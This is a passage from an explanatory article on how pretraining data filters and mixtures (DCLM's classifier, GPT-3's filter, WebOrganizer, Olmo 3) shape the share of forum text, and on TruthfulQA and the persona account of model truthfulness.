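Many of the negative words are remnants of web page layout. Blogs and older forums print "Posted" above each message and "Re:" before the title of a reply. The ELI5 and OpenHermes examples contained little of this text because they came from datasets rather than saved web pages. The classifier therefore partly separates clean data from web pages, regardless of the quality of the writing.

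This also means it treats different kinds of forum text differently. The same explanation would probably score higher on a page that labels it "Answer:" than in the comments under a newspaper article, surrounded by "Comment", "Posted" and "Re:". Question-and-answer pages did well overall, and Reddit, Physics Forums and a Stack Exchange site each supplied more of the selected text than Wikipedia.

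DCLM's recipe may give news low scores. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, trained a classifier using that recipe and looked at the pages with the most extreme scores. Many pages that scored 0% were well written and resembled news, including a list of donations by fashion and cosmetics companies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some pages that scored 100% were gibberish.

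Seo and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned to associate news with the negative examples, because news is common on the web and nearly absent from ELI5 and OpenHermes. The gibberish may have contained symbols that resemble the code and maths in OpenHermes. The word weights fit the explanation for news, since mentions of most years from 2009 to 2019 lower a page's score and news pages are full of dates. But Seo and colleagues were arguing for a rival filter, and they give examples rather than rates, so how much news the DCLM classifier removes remains unknown.

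### Whose writing GPT-3's filter favoured

Two years before DCLM, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined what GPT-3's data filter treated as "quality" in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*. They rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description, using Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as positive examples and random Common Crawl pages as negatives. Their copy told the two groups apart with about 92% accuracy.

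They then used it to score 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suited the purpose because they cover similar subjects everywhere, and census data are available on how wealthy, urban and educated each school's area is.

Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each factor had a modest effect when the others were held constant. An average score rose by about one percentage point if home values were twice as high, the school was four times as large, or the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. Together, the measured factors explained 14% of the variation between schools.

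Subject and style made a bigger difference. Among opinion articles, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and one about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered scores by about 5 points. Forum users often write in the first and second person, so the filter probably gave their posts lower scores too, although Gururangan and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to social media.

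The filter's scores were only weakly related to the grades of 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign learners (a correlation of 0.12). The assigned topic mattered far more. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored much higher than essays about whether to travel in a group. The filter also scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction.

The comparison most relevant to factual accuracy used news articles. Gururangan and colleagues scored 9,900 articles from outlets that a media-rating site classifies as factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets it classifies as unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two sets of scores (p = 0.085).

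The samples were too large for their size to explain this result. With this many articles, a p-value of 0.085 corresponds to a maximum gap of about two percentage points, so nearly the same share of reliable and unreliable articles would pass the filter at any cutoff. The ratings apply to whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet publishes plenty of accurate articles, so the test can't rule out that the filter detects errors within an outlet. But it does show that the filter is close to useless for telling reliable news outlets from unreliable ones.

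None of this tests the DCLM classifier directly. Its positive examples are different, and it may well give higher scores to informal writing. But the problem with factual reliability is likely to remain, because neither recipe includes labels for accuracy.

### Why better scores don't show that the pages are truer

A developer could reply that a filter's purpose is to produce a good model, so it doesn't matter which pages look good to people. Li and colleagues have evidence for this view. They asked 16 AI students and professors to judge whether 499 web pages would be useful for training, and compared their answers with the scores from several filters. One filter, AskLLM, prompts a language model to rate whether a page is worth training on. It ranked a page that people had approved above one they had rejected about 82% of the time. The best fastText filter did so only about 73% of the time,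 but it produced a better model, with a CORE score above 31 compared with 28.5 for AskLLM. The worst fastText filter matched people's judgements about as often as the best one did.

This is a good answer to the objection that a filter disagrees with essay graders or prize juries. It is a weaker answer to objections about truth, because developers want a truthful model for its own sake and have to check that the tests measure truthfulness.

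The DCLM classifier does improve test scores. Shum and colleagues, working independently, found that it raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average over seven tests from 28.1 to 31.2. A model trained on ten times as much unfiltered text scored 31.3. Li and colleagues also checked whether the improvement came from test questions in their corpus. They removed passages that overlapped with MMLU and trained a new model, which scored 52.7, compared with 51.8 for the original. MMLU consists largely of factual questions, so filtering does seem to improve factual accuracy on exams.

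But that could happen even if the selected pages were no more accurate than the rest. Explanatory pages may contain more of the knowledge that exams test than shop listings and match reports do. Pages in question-and-answer form also give a model practice at answering questions. These experiments don't separate such effects from a difference in accuracy, and Li and colleagues did not check whether claims on the pages they kept were true more often than those on the pages they discarded.

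Shum and colleagues' own filter favours pages where a model's ability to predict the text is a good guide to its test scores. It beat the DCLM classifier by 2.2 points in the same experiment. Wikipedia was its largest source, with 3.1% of the selected text, but the next three were a fan fiction site and two sites for erotic stories. Each of those three had at least six times the share it had in a random selection. Fiction can teach a model a lot about language and how people behave, but it is not a reliable source of facts.

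The tests also barely measure truthfulness, meaning whether a model avoids repeating popular falsehoods. Only one of the 53 tests in DCLM's full suite is specifically about common misconceptions. It has 219 questions and isn't part of CORE. A change of 10 points on this test would move the average of all 53 by less than 0.2, so a filter could make a model noticeably more likely to repeat misconceptions without affecting the headline score.

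A filter can change the share of false claims in a corpus even if it ignores truth. Suppose there are 1,000 web pages about goldfish memory. Half are question-and-answer pages, of which 40% repeat the three-second myth, and half are news articles, of which 10% do. The myth therefore appears on 25% of all pages. A filter then keeps 90 of the question-and-answer pages and 10 of the articles, chosen at random within each group. Now the myth is on 37 of the 100 remaining pages. If the two error rates were swapped, the same filter would reduce the myth's share from 25% to 13%. The DCLM classifier's effect on popular myths therefore depends on which kinds of page it favours and how accurate those pages are on the subject, neither of which can be inferred from a benchmark average.

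### Later corpora

The DCLM classifier remains in use. *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM dataset of about 10 trillion tokens selected from a corpus of 15 trillion. IBM ran the original DCLM classifier alongside one of its own, trained mainly on synthetic textbooks, stories and how-to articles. It combined both with other checks, such as how easy a page is to read, because filters that discard 90% of the web leave too little text for the first stage of training a large model. Whether a page is kept therefore depends less on its resemblance to ELI5 than it did in DCLM.

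In an updated version of their paper, Li and colleagues list Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, the Allen Institute's Olmo 2 and WebOrganizer as later work that built on DCLM's benchmark or methods. A Chinese corpus based its definition of good text partly on another forum, using Zhihu, a question-and-answer site similar to Quora, among its positive examples.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, still describe the DCLM classifier as widely used. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on the 40% of web pages that the classifier scored highest, on 40% chosen to be as varied as possible, and on a random selection. The classifier's pages gave the best average score on seven language tests, at 50.2%, compared with 48.9% for the varied pages and 47.7% for the random ones. But the model trained on the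 varied pages was better at predicting computer code, and it kept a small lead even when dedicated code files made up 30% of the training data. They suspect that the classifier discards too many pages containing code, even though Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, is among its largest sources.

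## Raising the share of question-and-answer forums and comment sections

The DCLM classifier changes how much forum text a model trains on, but only as a side effect of scoring pages one at a time. A developer could instead choose the share directly, but would need to know which pages in a crawl are forum pages. Common Crawl stores each page's address and contents but not its type. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built WebOrganizer, a tool that labels pages by type, and then looked for the mixture of types that gives a model the best test scores.

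### Labelling pages by topic and format

WebOrganizer gives each page one of 24 topics, such as Health or Games, and one of 24 formats, such as News Article or Tutorial. Two of the formats consist mainly of forum text. "Q&A Forum" covers sites with an explicit question-and-answer layout, such as Quora and Stack Exchange. "Comment Section" covers Reddit, other discussion forums, and the comments under articles and blog posts. Wettig and colleagues combined these into one format because language models had trouble telling them apart. A Reddit ELI5 thread therefore probably counts as a comment section, even though it consists of a question and its answers.

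To label the pages, they gave the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 each page's address and text and asked it to choose from the list. Running that model on a whole crawl would cost far too much, so they trained a 140-million-parameter classifier to imitate it, first on a million labels from a smaller Llama model and then on 80,000 from the large one. The large model was at least 75% confident on 79% of pages. On those pages, the classifier chose the same format 91.8% of the time overall and 80.5% of the time for the format it handled worst.

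Wettig and colleagues labelled 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl after removing spam and duplicates. Comment sections made up 8.3% of the text and Q&A forums 0.8%.

These figures are approximate. The classifier labels each page only with its most prominent format, so a long article with a few comments counts as a news article. Personal blogs (22.9%) and user reviews (1.9%) are separate formats. Labelling errors also matter more for a small category. If the classifier mislabelled 0.2% of the crawl as Q&A forums, those errors would make up a quarter of everything with that label.

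### Searching for the best mixture

To choose the shares, Wettig and colleagues adapted a method from *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). For the 24 formats, it works like this:

1. Draw 512 random mixtures. Q&A forums might supply 0.1% of the tokens in one and 4% in another. Train a small model, with 50 million parameters, on 1 billion tokens of each.
2. Measure how well each small model predicts the correct answers to a test. The measure is bits per byte, −log₂ p(correct answer | question) divided by the length of the answer in bytes, so lower is better.
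3. Fit a regression, a formula that predicts this number from the 24 shares. Wettig and colleagues used one that adds up the results of many small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the shares.
4. Try millions of mixtures in the regression, which takes almost no computing, and pick the one with the lowest predicted value. Train a larger model on that mixture.

The larger model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 29 billion tokens. Training all 512 small models took about 360 hours in total on an H100 chip, roughly as much compute as training two of the larger models.

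The search could not raise any format above 6.5 times its share of the crawl. The larger model needed about 30 of the 200 billion tokens, so a higher multiple would have meant repeating pages. Q&A forums could therefore reach 5.2% at most. The search also penalised mixtures that differed greatly from the crawl.

To check the regression, Wettig and colleagues set aside 50 of the small models and used it to predict their order from best to worst. For formats, the correlation between the predicted and actual order was 0.86 on one test and 0.94 on the other, where 1 is a perfect match. This shows that the method works for small models, but not that the same mixture is best for a large one.

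### Two tests, two mixtures

Wettig and colleagues searched for the best mixture for MMLU, the exam questions in 57 subjects, for HellaSwag, a test of predicting how an everyday scene continues, and for the average of the two. The table shows the percentage of the training text in the two forum formats and in some other formats whose shares changed a lot.

| Format | Crawl | Best for MMLU | Best for HellaSwag | Best for both |
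| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q&A forums | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| Tutorials | 3.6 | 5.3 | 20.2 | 20.3 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 16.8 | 1.9 | 16.9 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 26.4 | 31.5 | 19.7 |

The MMLU mixture has three times the crawl's share of Q&A forums, while the HellaSwag mixture has less of both kinds of forum text. These differences fit the content of the tests. An exam question about physics or law resembles a question on Stack Exchange, where the answer often states the fact being tested. HellaSwag tests knowledge of what people do next when they wax a ski or bake a cake, and tutorials describe such actions in order, which comment threads seldom do. Many HellaSwag questions also come from WikiHow, a site of how-to guides that WebOrganizer counts as tutorials, so part of the increase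 in tutorials may simply reflect the source of the questions.

The mixture for both tests has nearly the same share of forum text as the crawl (9.0% versus 9.1%), but more of it comes from Q&A forums and less from comment sections.

Its 2.8% share for Q&A forums is higher than the share in either single-test mixture (2.4% and 0.5%), though a compromise would be expected to fall between them. Formats can interact, so Q&A pages may be more useful alongside many tutorials, but the difference could also be noise. Wettig and colleagues warn that the predicted mixtures are sensitive to noise because they are based on relatively few small runs.

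Topics changed even more. The MMLU mixture raised Science & Technology from 4.1% to 26.3% and cut Social Life, which covers family, friends and relationships, from 4.8% to 0.1%. Wettig and colleagues multiplied the topic and format shares to combine them, which is reasonable because topic and format are nearly independent in the crawl. Q&A pages about science, such as those on Physics Stack Exchange, would then need about 19 times their natural share (6.4 × 3). The crawl doesn't contain that many, so the model trains on every such page. Q&A pages about relationships fall to less than a tenth of their natural share, even though the share of Q&A pages overall rises.

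### The effect on test scores

Wettig and colleagues trained larger models on the mixtures for both tests. They also combined the mixtures with two quality classifiers, DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu, which imitates Llama 3's ratings of how educational a page is. They used the mixture to decide how much text to take from each topic and format, and the classifier to choose the best-scoring pages within each.

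| Training text | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of nine tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random pages from the crawl | 30.3 | 57.5 | 51.6 |
| Format mixture | 31.7 | 60.9 | 53.4 |
| Topic mixture | 31.4 | 56.2 | 53.7 |
| Topic and format mixture | 32.7 | 60.1 | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 34.3 | 56.0 | 54.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu with topic and format mixture | 34.2 | 62.5 | 56.2 |
| DCLM classifier | 33.4 | 59.0 | 55.1 |
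| DCLM classifier with topic and format mixture | 33.8 | 63.1 | 56.1 |

The mixture alone raised the average by 3 points, slightly more than FineWeb-Edu did, and the two together raised it by 4.6. Each row is from one model, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. But the mixture improved the average in all three settings (random pages and both classifiers), which would be unlikely by chance. The gain on HellaSwag with FineWeb-Edu is especially large because that filter discarded much of the everyday text the test requires.

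None of this shows that the extra Q&A pages helped. The format mixture moved about 31% of the training text into tutorials and academic writing and only 2% into Q&A forums, so the other changes could account for the whole improvement. For the same reason, the better scores don't show that the comment sections it removed were harmful. Isolating the effect of Q&A text would require training a model with more of it and everything else in its usual proportions, which Wettig and colleagues did not do.

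Adding two percentage points of Q&A text may still matter more than it sounds, because people ask questions on Q&A forums far more often than in, say, product descriptions. Suppose some wording of the goldfish question is 100 times as common in Q&A text as in the rest of the corpus. If Q&A forums make up 0.8% of the text, the source-mixture equation gives a probability of 80 / (80 + 99.2), or 45%, that the question comes from one. At 2.8%, the probability is 280 / (280 + 97.2), or 74%, which makes Q&A forums the main influence on the answer.

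Whether the answer gets better depends on how often those forums repeat the myth. The search could not reflect this, because it measures only the probability of the correct answer. If a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3, its result is the same whether the other 0.7 goes to a popular myth or to nonsense. None of the nine final tests targets popular misconceptions either.

RegMix would work with a different target. Its 512 random mixtures don't depend on the test, so researchers could test the same small models on questions about common misconceptions, then fit a new regression to look for the mixture that gives the myths the least probability. But models with 50 million parameters may have learned too little for their answers to be informative.

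### How quality classifiers change the mixture

Filtering with a quality classifier also sets the mix of formats, because some formats score higher than others. For each classifier, Wettig and colleagues kept the 30 billion highest-scoring tokens out of 200 billion and counted the formats among them.

| Format | Crawl | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q&A forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
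| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge articles, such as Wikipedia's | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |

Forum text makes up 15% of what the DCLM classifier selects and 5.6% of what FineWeb-Edu selects. A developer who switches between them therefore changes the share of forum text almost threefold, perhaps without meaning to.

The DCLM classifier kept 15% of the crawl overall, but these counts suggest that it kept only roughly 6.5% of the text in news articles. It kept about 22% of the text in comment sections and nearly half of the text in Q&A forums.

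Wettig and colleagues measured how much of each classifier's benefit comes from its mixture of topics and formats by training models on randomly chosen pages in the same proportions as the classifier's selections. FineWeb-Edu's proportions alone produced 84% of its average gain, but DCLM's produced only 35%.

Both percentages are ratios of small differences, so they are imprecise. FineWeb-Edu gained 2.6 points and its proportions alone gained 2.2. If the second model had scored half a point lower or higher by chance, the percentage would have been 65% or 104%. The same change would put DCLM's figure at 20% or 49%. The difference between the classifiers is probably still real.

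Most of the DCLM classifier's benefit seems to come from which pages it selects within each topic and format, not from its larger share of forum text. Its word weights suggest that, among comment sections, it may be replacing comments under news articles with Reddit threads. WebOrganizer can't be used to confirm this, because it gives both the same label.

Wettig and colleagues also note that their labels don't capture factual errors or misspellings, and suggest that scores for individual documents might. But neither classifier was trained on accuracy labels, so the DCLM classifier could be choosing more accurate forum threads or just more fluent ones.

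### Comment sections and questions about social situations

One of the nine tests, Social IQa, asks about social situations, where an effect of forum text seems most likely to show. Wettig and colleagues did not analyse it in relation to comment sections, but their scores allow a rough comparison of six models:

| Training text | Comment sections | Social IQa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | 4.4% | 47.9 |
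| Format mixture for HellaSwag | 4.8% | 48.7 |
| Format mixture for both tests | 6.2% | 47.4 |
| Random pages | 8.3% | 49.9 |
| Format mixture for MMLU | 8.7% | 50.6 |
| DCLM classifier | 12.4% | 50.7 |

The three models with the most comment text have the three highest scores, but this is weak evidence of an effect. The pattern disappears when the topics change as well. The combined topic and format mixture for HellaSwag, with a target of 4.8% comment sections, scored 50.3, and the one for MMLU, with a target of 8.7%, scored 48.3. The differences are also no larger than chance can produce between runs of this size, and anyone who looks through nine tests is likely to find a pattern in one of them. The pattern is worth testing with repeated runs that change only the share of comment sections.

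### Whether small models can choose for large ones

RegMix relies on what Liu and colleagues call rank invariance, the assumption that the better of two data mixtures for a small model is also better for a large one. They tested it on 17 sources from the Pile, including Stack Exchange and Hacker News. A regression fitted to 512 models that they describe as having 1 million parameters ranked 64 mixtures by how well 1-billion-parameter models trained on them would predict ordinary web pages. The ranking was nearly right, with a correlation of 0.97.

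Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Olmix* and got a weaker result. Models with 1 million parameters poorly predicted the results of models with 1 billion (a correlation of 0.73), while those with 15 million or more predicted them well (about 0.89 or higher). *Olmix* also reports that, according to RegMix's public code, its "1 million" models had closer to 15 million parameters, which may explain the disagreement. By this standard, the 50-million-parameter models that Wettig and colleagues used were large enough to choose a mixture for a model about the size of their final one.

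It is much less clear that the mixture would suit a model trained on trillions of tokens. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) shows a case where the ranking of sources by importance reversed when the training data grew tenfold. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that larger models do best with more knowledge-rich text and less maths and code. Neither result shows whether the best share of forum text would rise or fall. The second is hard to apply to Q&A forums because they contain a lot of both knowledge and code.

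Raising a small source also becomes harder as training grows, because the pages run out. Chen and colleagues deal with this by adding a limit to the search:

share of source j ≤ k × Nⱼ / R

Here Nⱼ is the number of tokens available from the source, R is the number of training tokens, and k is the maximum number of times each page may be used. They cite earlier work in which up to four passes over the same text did almost no harm. Suppose a developer has 8 trillion tokens of web pages, 0.8% of them from Q&A forums, and wants to train on 4.5 trillion tokens with 2.8% from Q&A forums. The developer would need 126 billion forum tokens and have 64 billion, so training would take about two passes over the forum text. Scarcity would therefore not rule out the share that Wettig and colleagues found, even for a fairly large model.

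*LinMix* (2026) follows up on combining topics and formats, using the same 200-billion-token corpus. It assigns weights directly to 288 pairs of topic and format instead of multiplying two separate sets of shares. A search over pairs can raise the share of Q&A pages about software without raising the share about religion. The 288 pairs are the most common half of all possible pairs and cover 94% of the text. An average Q&A pair holds only about 0.03% of the corpus, so some Q&A pairs were probably left out.

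### What Olmo 3 did with forum text

The largest well-documented use of WebOrganizer is the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, whose models have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. According to *Olmo 3*, the team divided its web pages "only by topic, not format". It used the Olmix method to choose the topic shares, testing them on models with 30 million parameters, and ended up with much more text about science, maths and software. At 1 billion parameters, models trained with the new topic shares predicted correct answers better on average, though they did slightly worse on 13 of 54 tests.

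The team therefore did not set a share for Q&A forums or comment sections. Their shares followed from the topic weights and from a quality classifier, which the team trained on ELI5 and OpenHermes, as DCLM did, and on two collections of chatbot conversations. This classifier had more influence than a simple filter, because the team repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times and dropped the worst. If it scores formats roughly as the DCLM classifier does, it raised the share of forum text within each topic. But the emphasis on science reduced the share of topics such as entertainment, where people comment a lot, so the overall share of forum text could have risen or fallen.

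The team did add forum material deliberately in the stage after pretraining, which developers call midtraining. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* lists a Stack Exchange collection among its sources for this stage. The midtraining mixture for Olmo 3 has no separate Stack Exchange collection, but 5.9% of it is a dataset called Reddit-to-Flashcards. To make it, the team picked subreddits on academic subjects and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite posts and their comments as multiple-choice questions. The mixture contains about 100 million of these documents, averaging 58 tokens each.

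The team tested continued training on 5 billion tokens of flashcards and 5 billion tokens of web pages. The model scored 3 points higher on MMLU, and more than 2 points higher on a group of multiple-choice tests outside science and maths, than with 10 billion tokens of web pages alone. The topic shares that had helped in pretraining made no difference at this stage, so the team went back to the natural shares.

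Some of the flashcards' benefit probably comes from practice with multiple-choice questions, since MMLU consists of them. Another dataset in the same mixture, made of questions and answers that a language model wrote from ordinary web pages, raised scores on the same group of tests by 1.9 points over a run on top-quality pages. The two datasets' gains are only loosely comparable because the baselines differ, but the result suggests that much of the flashcards' gain does not depend on Reddit. A cleaner test would compare equal numbers of flashcards made from Reddit threads and from textbook pages.

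Rewriting also changes what a model can learn from a forum. A flashcard keeps a claim from the thread but loses the slang, the jokes and the other users' objections. If GPT-4o mini corrects a commenter's mistake, the model trained on the flashcards gets better information than the thread contained. But if GPT-4o mini marks the mistake as the right answer, that model trains on the error as an exam answer, without the reply that pointed it out.

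## Popular misconceptions and the idea of a truthful persona

Most tests used to choose filters and mixtures consist of exam questions, which seldom offer a popular myth as an answer. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses such myths to test whether models repeat false claims because people often write them. It became the standard test of truthfulness, and other researchers used it to develop a theory of how a model might tell reliable writers from unreliable ones.

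### Falsehoods learned by imitation

A model can give a false answer because it learned too little from its training text. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14,812, although the product is 152,643. More training or a bigger model should reduce such errors.

But GPT-3 also wrote that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis, a myth many people have repeated online. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer with a high probability given the training text. A model that fits its corpus better should produce more of these, for the same reason that the best-fitting model in the goldfish example repeats the goldfish myth as often as the corpus does.

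TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. The researchers began with questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned about the model's weaknesses to write 380 more without testing them first.

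An answer is truthful if it contains no false claims, so "I have no comment" counts as truthful. People therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. With instructions that encouraged truthful answers, GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

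The finding that larger models did worse attracted the most attention. The table shows the scores of GPT-3 models given ordinary question-answering instructions. The last column is the third column divided by the second.

| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative | True, among informative answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22% |
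| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |

Larger models asserted more falsehoods, mainly because they gave fewer uninformative answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. At every model size, about one in five informative answers was true.

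The scores also allow a rough comparison of corpora, because three of the models are about the same size. GPT-2 was trained on pages linked from Reddit, GPT-3 on filtered web pages and other sources, and GPT-Neo on the Pile. Their answers were true 29%, 32% and 38% of the time, respectively, but GPT-Neo also gave the most uninformative answers. Among informative answers, the three models were almost equal, at 23%, 22% and 22%. These scores show no effect from the choice of corpus, though other differences between the models could hide one.

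Lin and colleagues considered whether models answered falsely because of the questions' odd phrasing rather than because of myths. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models then did better than smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. Both results suggest that the phrasing did not cause the false answers.

But these checks don't measure how often each myth appears in a training corpus, so the link between frequency and falsehood is an inference. They also can't show where a model learned a myth. For example, GPT-3 wrote that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's fiction. A model could learn that from a plot summary as easily as from a misinformed forum user.

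### Later scores and doubts about the test

The pattern of larger models doing worse did not last. OpenAI's InstructGPT, fine-tuned on human preferences, and WebGPT, which could search the web, both beat the original GPT-3. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update from the test's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest. It puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now several generations old, close to the human level.

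According to the update, scores also seem to improve with size among recent base models, although these still score well below assistants of similar general ability. Post-training therefore probably accounts for much of the progress. Under the simplest account of imitation, larger base models should instead repeat more myths, because they fit the same text better. But the training text has also changed, since newer corpora are more heavily filtered and some may contain the test itself.

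In *BenchMarker* (2026), Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues found 47% of TruthfulQA's items on the web. Such leaks tended to raise scores across the 12 tests they examined. A model that has seen a question next to its correct answer may get it right without being any less likely to repeat other myths.

The multiple-choice version, which is easier to score than written answers, had another problem. It originally offered one right answer and several wrong ones, many of them paraphrases of each other. Since only one answer could be right, a model could rule out any that meant the same thing without knowing anything about the subject. The 2025 update replaced this format with a choice between one true and one false answer. Models scored similarly on both versions, which suggests that they had not relied much on ruling out paraphrases.

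The new version also has weaknesses. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) gave a simple classifier six facts about each answer, including its length, how many negations it contains and how much it hedges. Without seeing the question, the classifier correctly labelled 68.9% of answers as true or false, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of its advantage came from counting words such as "no" and "not".

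They also cite a language model that got 83% right after being fine-tuned to choose between the answers without seeing the question. That figure is less damaging than it looks, because anyone who knows the subject can recognise "Cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis" as true without reading a question. A denial is also often the right reply to a myth, but a model could score well by learning to prefer denials even if it doesn't know the facts.

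Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs with the strongest clues to the answer, leaving 476 of 790. The same classifier was right on only 52.2% of these. Fourteen open models ranked in much the same order on the cleaned set as on the full one (a correlation of 0.915), so the clues had not greatly distorted their ranking.

Many TruthfulQA questions also contain a false presupposition. One asks for a reasonable defence against someone you suspect of being a vampire. The right response is to reject the premise, so the test partly measures willingness to contradict the person asking. This may help explain why GPT-4chan, a model fine-tuned on 4chan posts, scored higher than the model it was based on.

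### Inferring what kind of writer would answer

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model can learn to separate truth from error, rather than just repeat the most common claim, without anyone labelling the training text. The argument starts from the observation that the BBC and the *New York Times* tend to agree with each other and write in similar ways, while conspiracy sites make different claims in a different style. A model that predicts text well should learn these differences.

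They call a group of similar writers a persona. Given a question, a model estimates which group is likely to be writing and then answers as that group would, as in the source-mixture equation but with groups of writers in place of sources. The new part of the hypothesis is that a model can generalize its estimate of a group's reliability to other subjects. If it has learned that a certain kind of writer is right about vaccines and knuckles, it can predict that the same kind of writer will be right about goldfish. This works only if reliable writers have something in common that the model can detect.

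To test whether a model makes such an estimate, Joshi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a small open assistant. They recorded the numbers inside the network as it read each question, before it began to answer. A fine-tuned GPT-3 model judged whether each answer was truthful. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict that judgment from the recorded numbers.

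The probe reached an F1 score of about 65%. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of real positive cases it finds.) The probe did no better than guessing when it had only the standard instructions that came before every question, and it improved as Alpaca processed more of the question. It also beat guessing in five of the six largest categories, so it was not just detecting the topic.

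That is a modest result. The best probes were right about 70% of the time, while predicting "false" every time would be right about 61% of the time, because Alpaca answered about 61% of the questions in a test sample falsely. The probe may also have detected something simpler than a kind of writer. A question about how to fend off vampires is likely to get a false answer because of its premise, and Joshi and colleagues suggest that the signal probably reflects style or false presuppositions.

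### Training on unrelated truths and falsehoods

In their second experiment, they fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 20%. Learning that blood type has no influence on personality gives a model no information about what happens if you crack your knuckles, so any improvement should come from a general change in how it answers. They trained a second copy on false answers, and two more on ordinary questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and MS MARCO, a collection of search questions.

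The table shows the percentage of truthful answers. The last column comes from 83 questions based on a separate collection of misconceptions, with any that resembled TruthfulQA removed.

| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, judged by a model | TruthfulQA, judged by people | Other misconceptions, judged by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
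| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

The changes on TruthfulQA were far too large to be due to chance. They also appeared when whole categories, such as superstitions and conspiracies, were missing from the fine-tuning questions. A quarter of the fine-tuning data worked as well as all of it, which fits the idea that the model already contained the knowledge and fine-tuning only taught it which kind of answer to give.

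Training on ordinary trivia did not make the model more truthful, and TriviaQA made it less truthful, so practice at answering questions isn't enough. Trivia questions rarely need their premise corrected, so they may have taught the model always to supply the expected name or date.

The evidence outside TruthfulQA is weaker. On another set of myths, training on truths raised the model's truthfulness score from 54.2 to 59.4, while training on falsehoods lowered it to 30.7. This set has only 83 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The rise could easily be chance, but the fall is too large to put down to chance.

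A model trained on TruthfulQA's true answers might also have learned to say "no", and the trivia experiments can't rule this out because trivia answers contain few denials. A better control would use surprising claims that are true, such as that bananas are slightly radioactive. A model that has learned to answer like a reliable writer should agree with these claims, while one that has learned to deny things should reject them.

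Namjoo and colleagues ran a related test on classifiers. They trained the classifiers on nine models' internal representations of TruthfulQA's answers, then tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the denials, hedges and length typical of a true one. The classifier based on Llama 3.2 chose the true answer only 26.7% of the time, far worse than guessing. Training it on the cleaned set raised this to 45.0%. On normally written pairs, the original version scored 63.4% and the retrained one 61.1%. Some of the other classifiers hardly changed, so the effect of answer style varies between models. But the result makes it likely that at least part of the gain from fine-tuning on TruthfulQA was a change of style.

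### An arithmetic world with two kinds of writer

Nobody can change who wrote what on the web to see how that affects what a model learns, so Joshi and colleagues trained tiny models from scratch on invented equations, each labelled with an invented writer.

Each equation used a made-up symbol with two possible meanings. For example, 3 ⊕ 2 is 5 if ⊕ means addition and 1 if it means subtraction. The researchers randomly declared one meaning of each symbol true and the other false. A truthful writer used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and an untruthful one at most 20% of the time.

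In one experiment's training data, writers A, B and C used all four symbols, while writers D to G used only the first three. D was usually wrong about all three, G was usually right, and E and F were mixed. The experiment tested how the model would complete an equation by G that used the fourth symbol.

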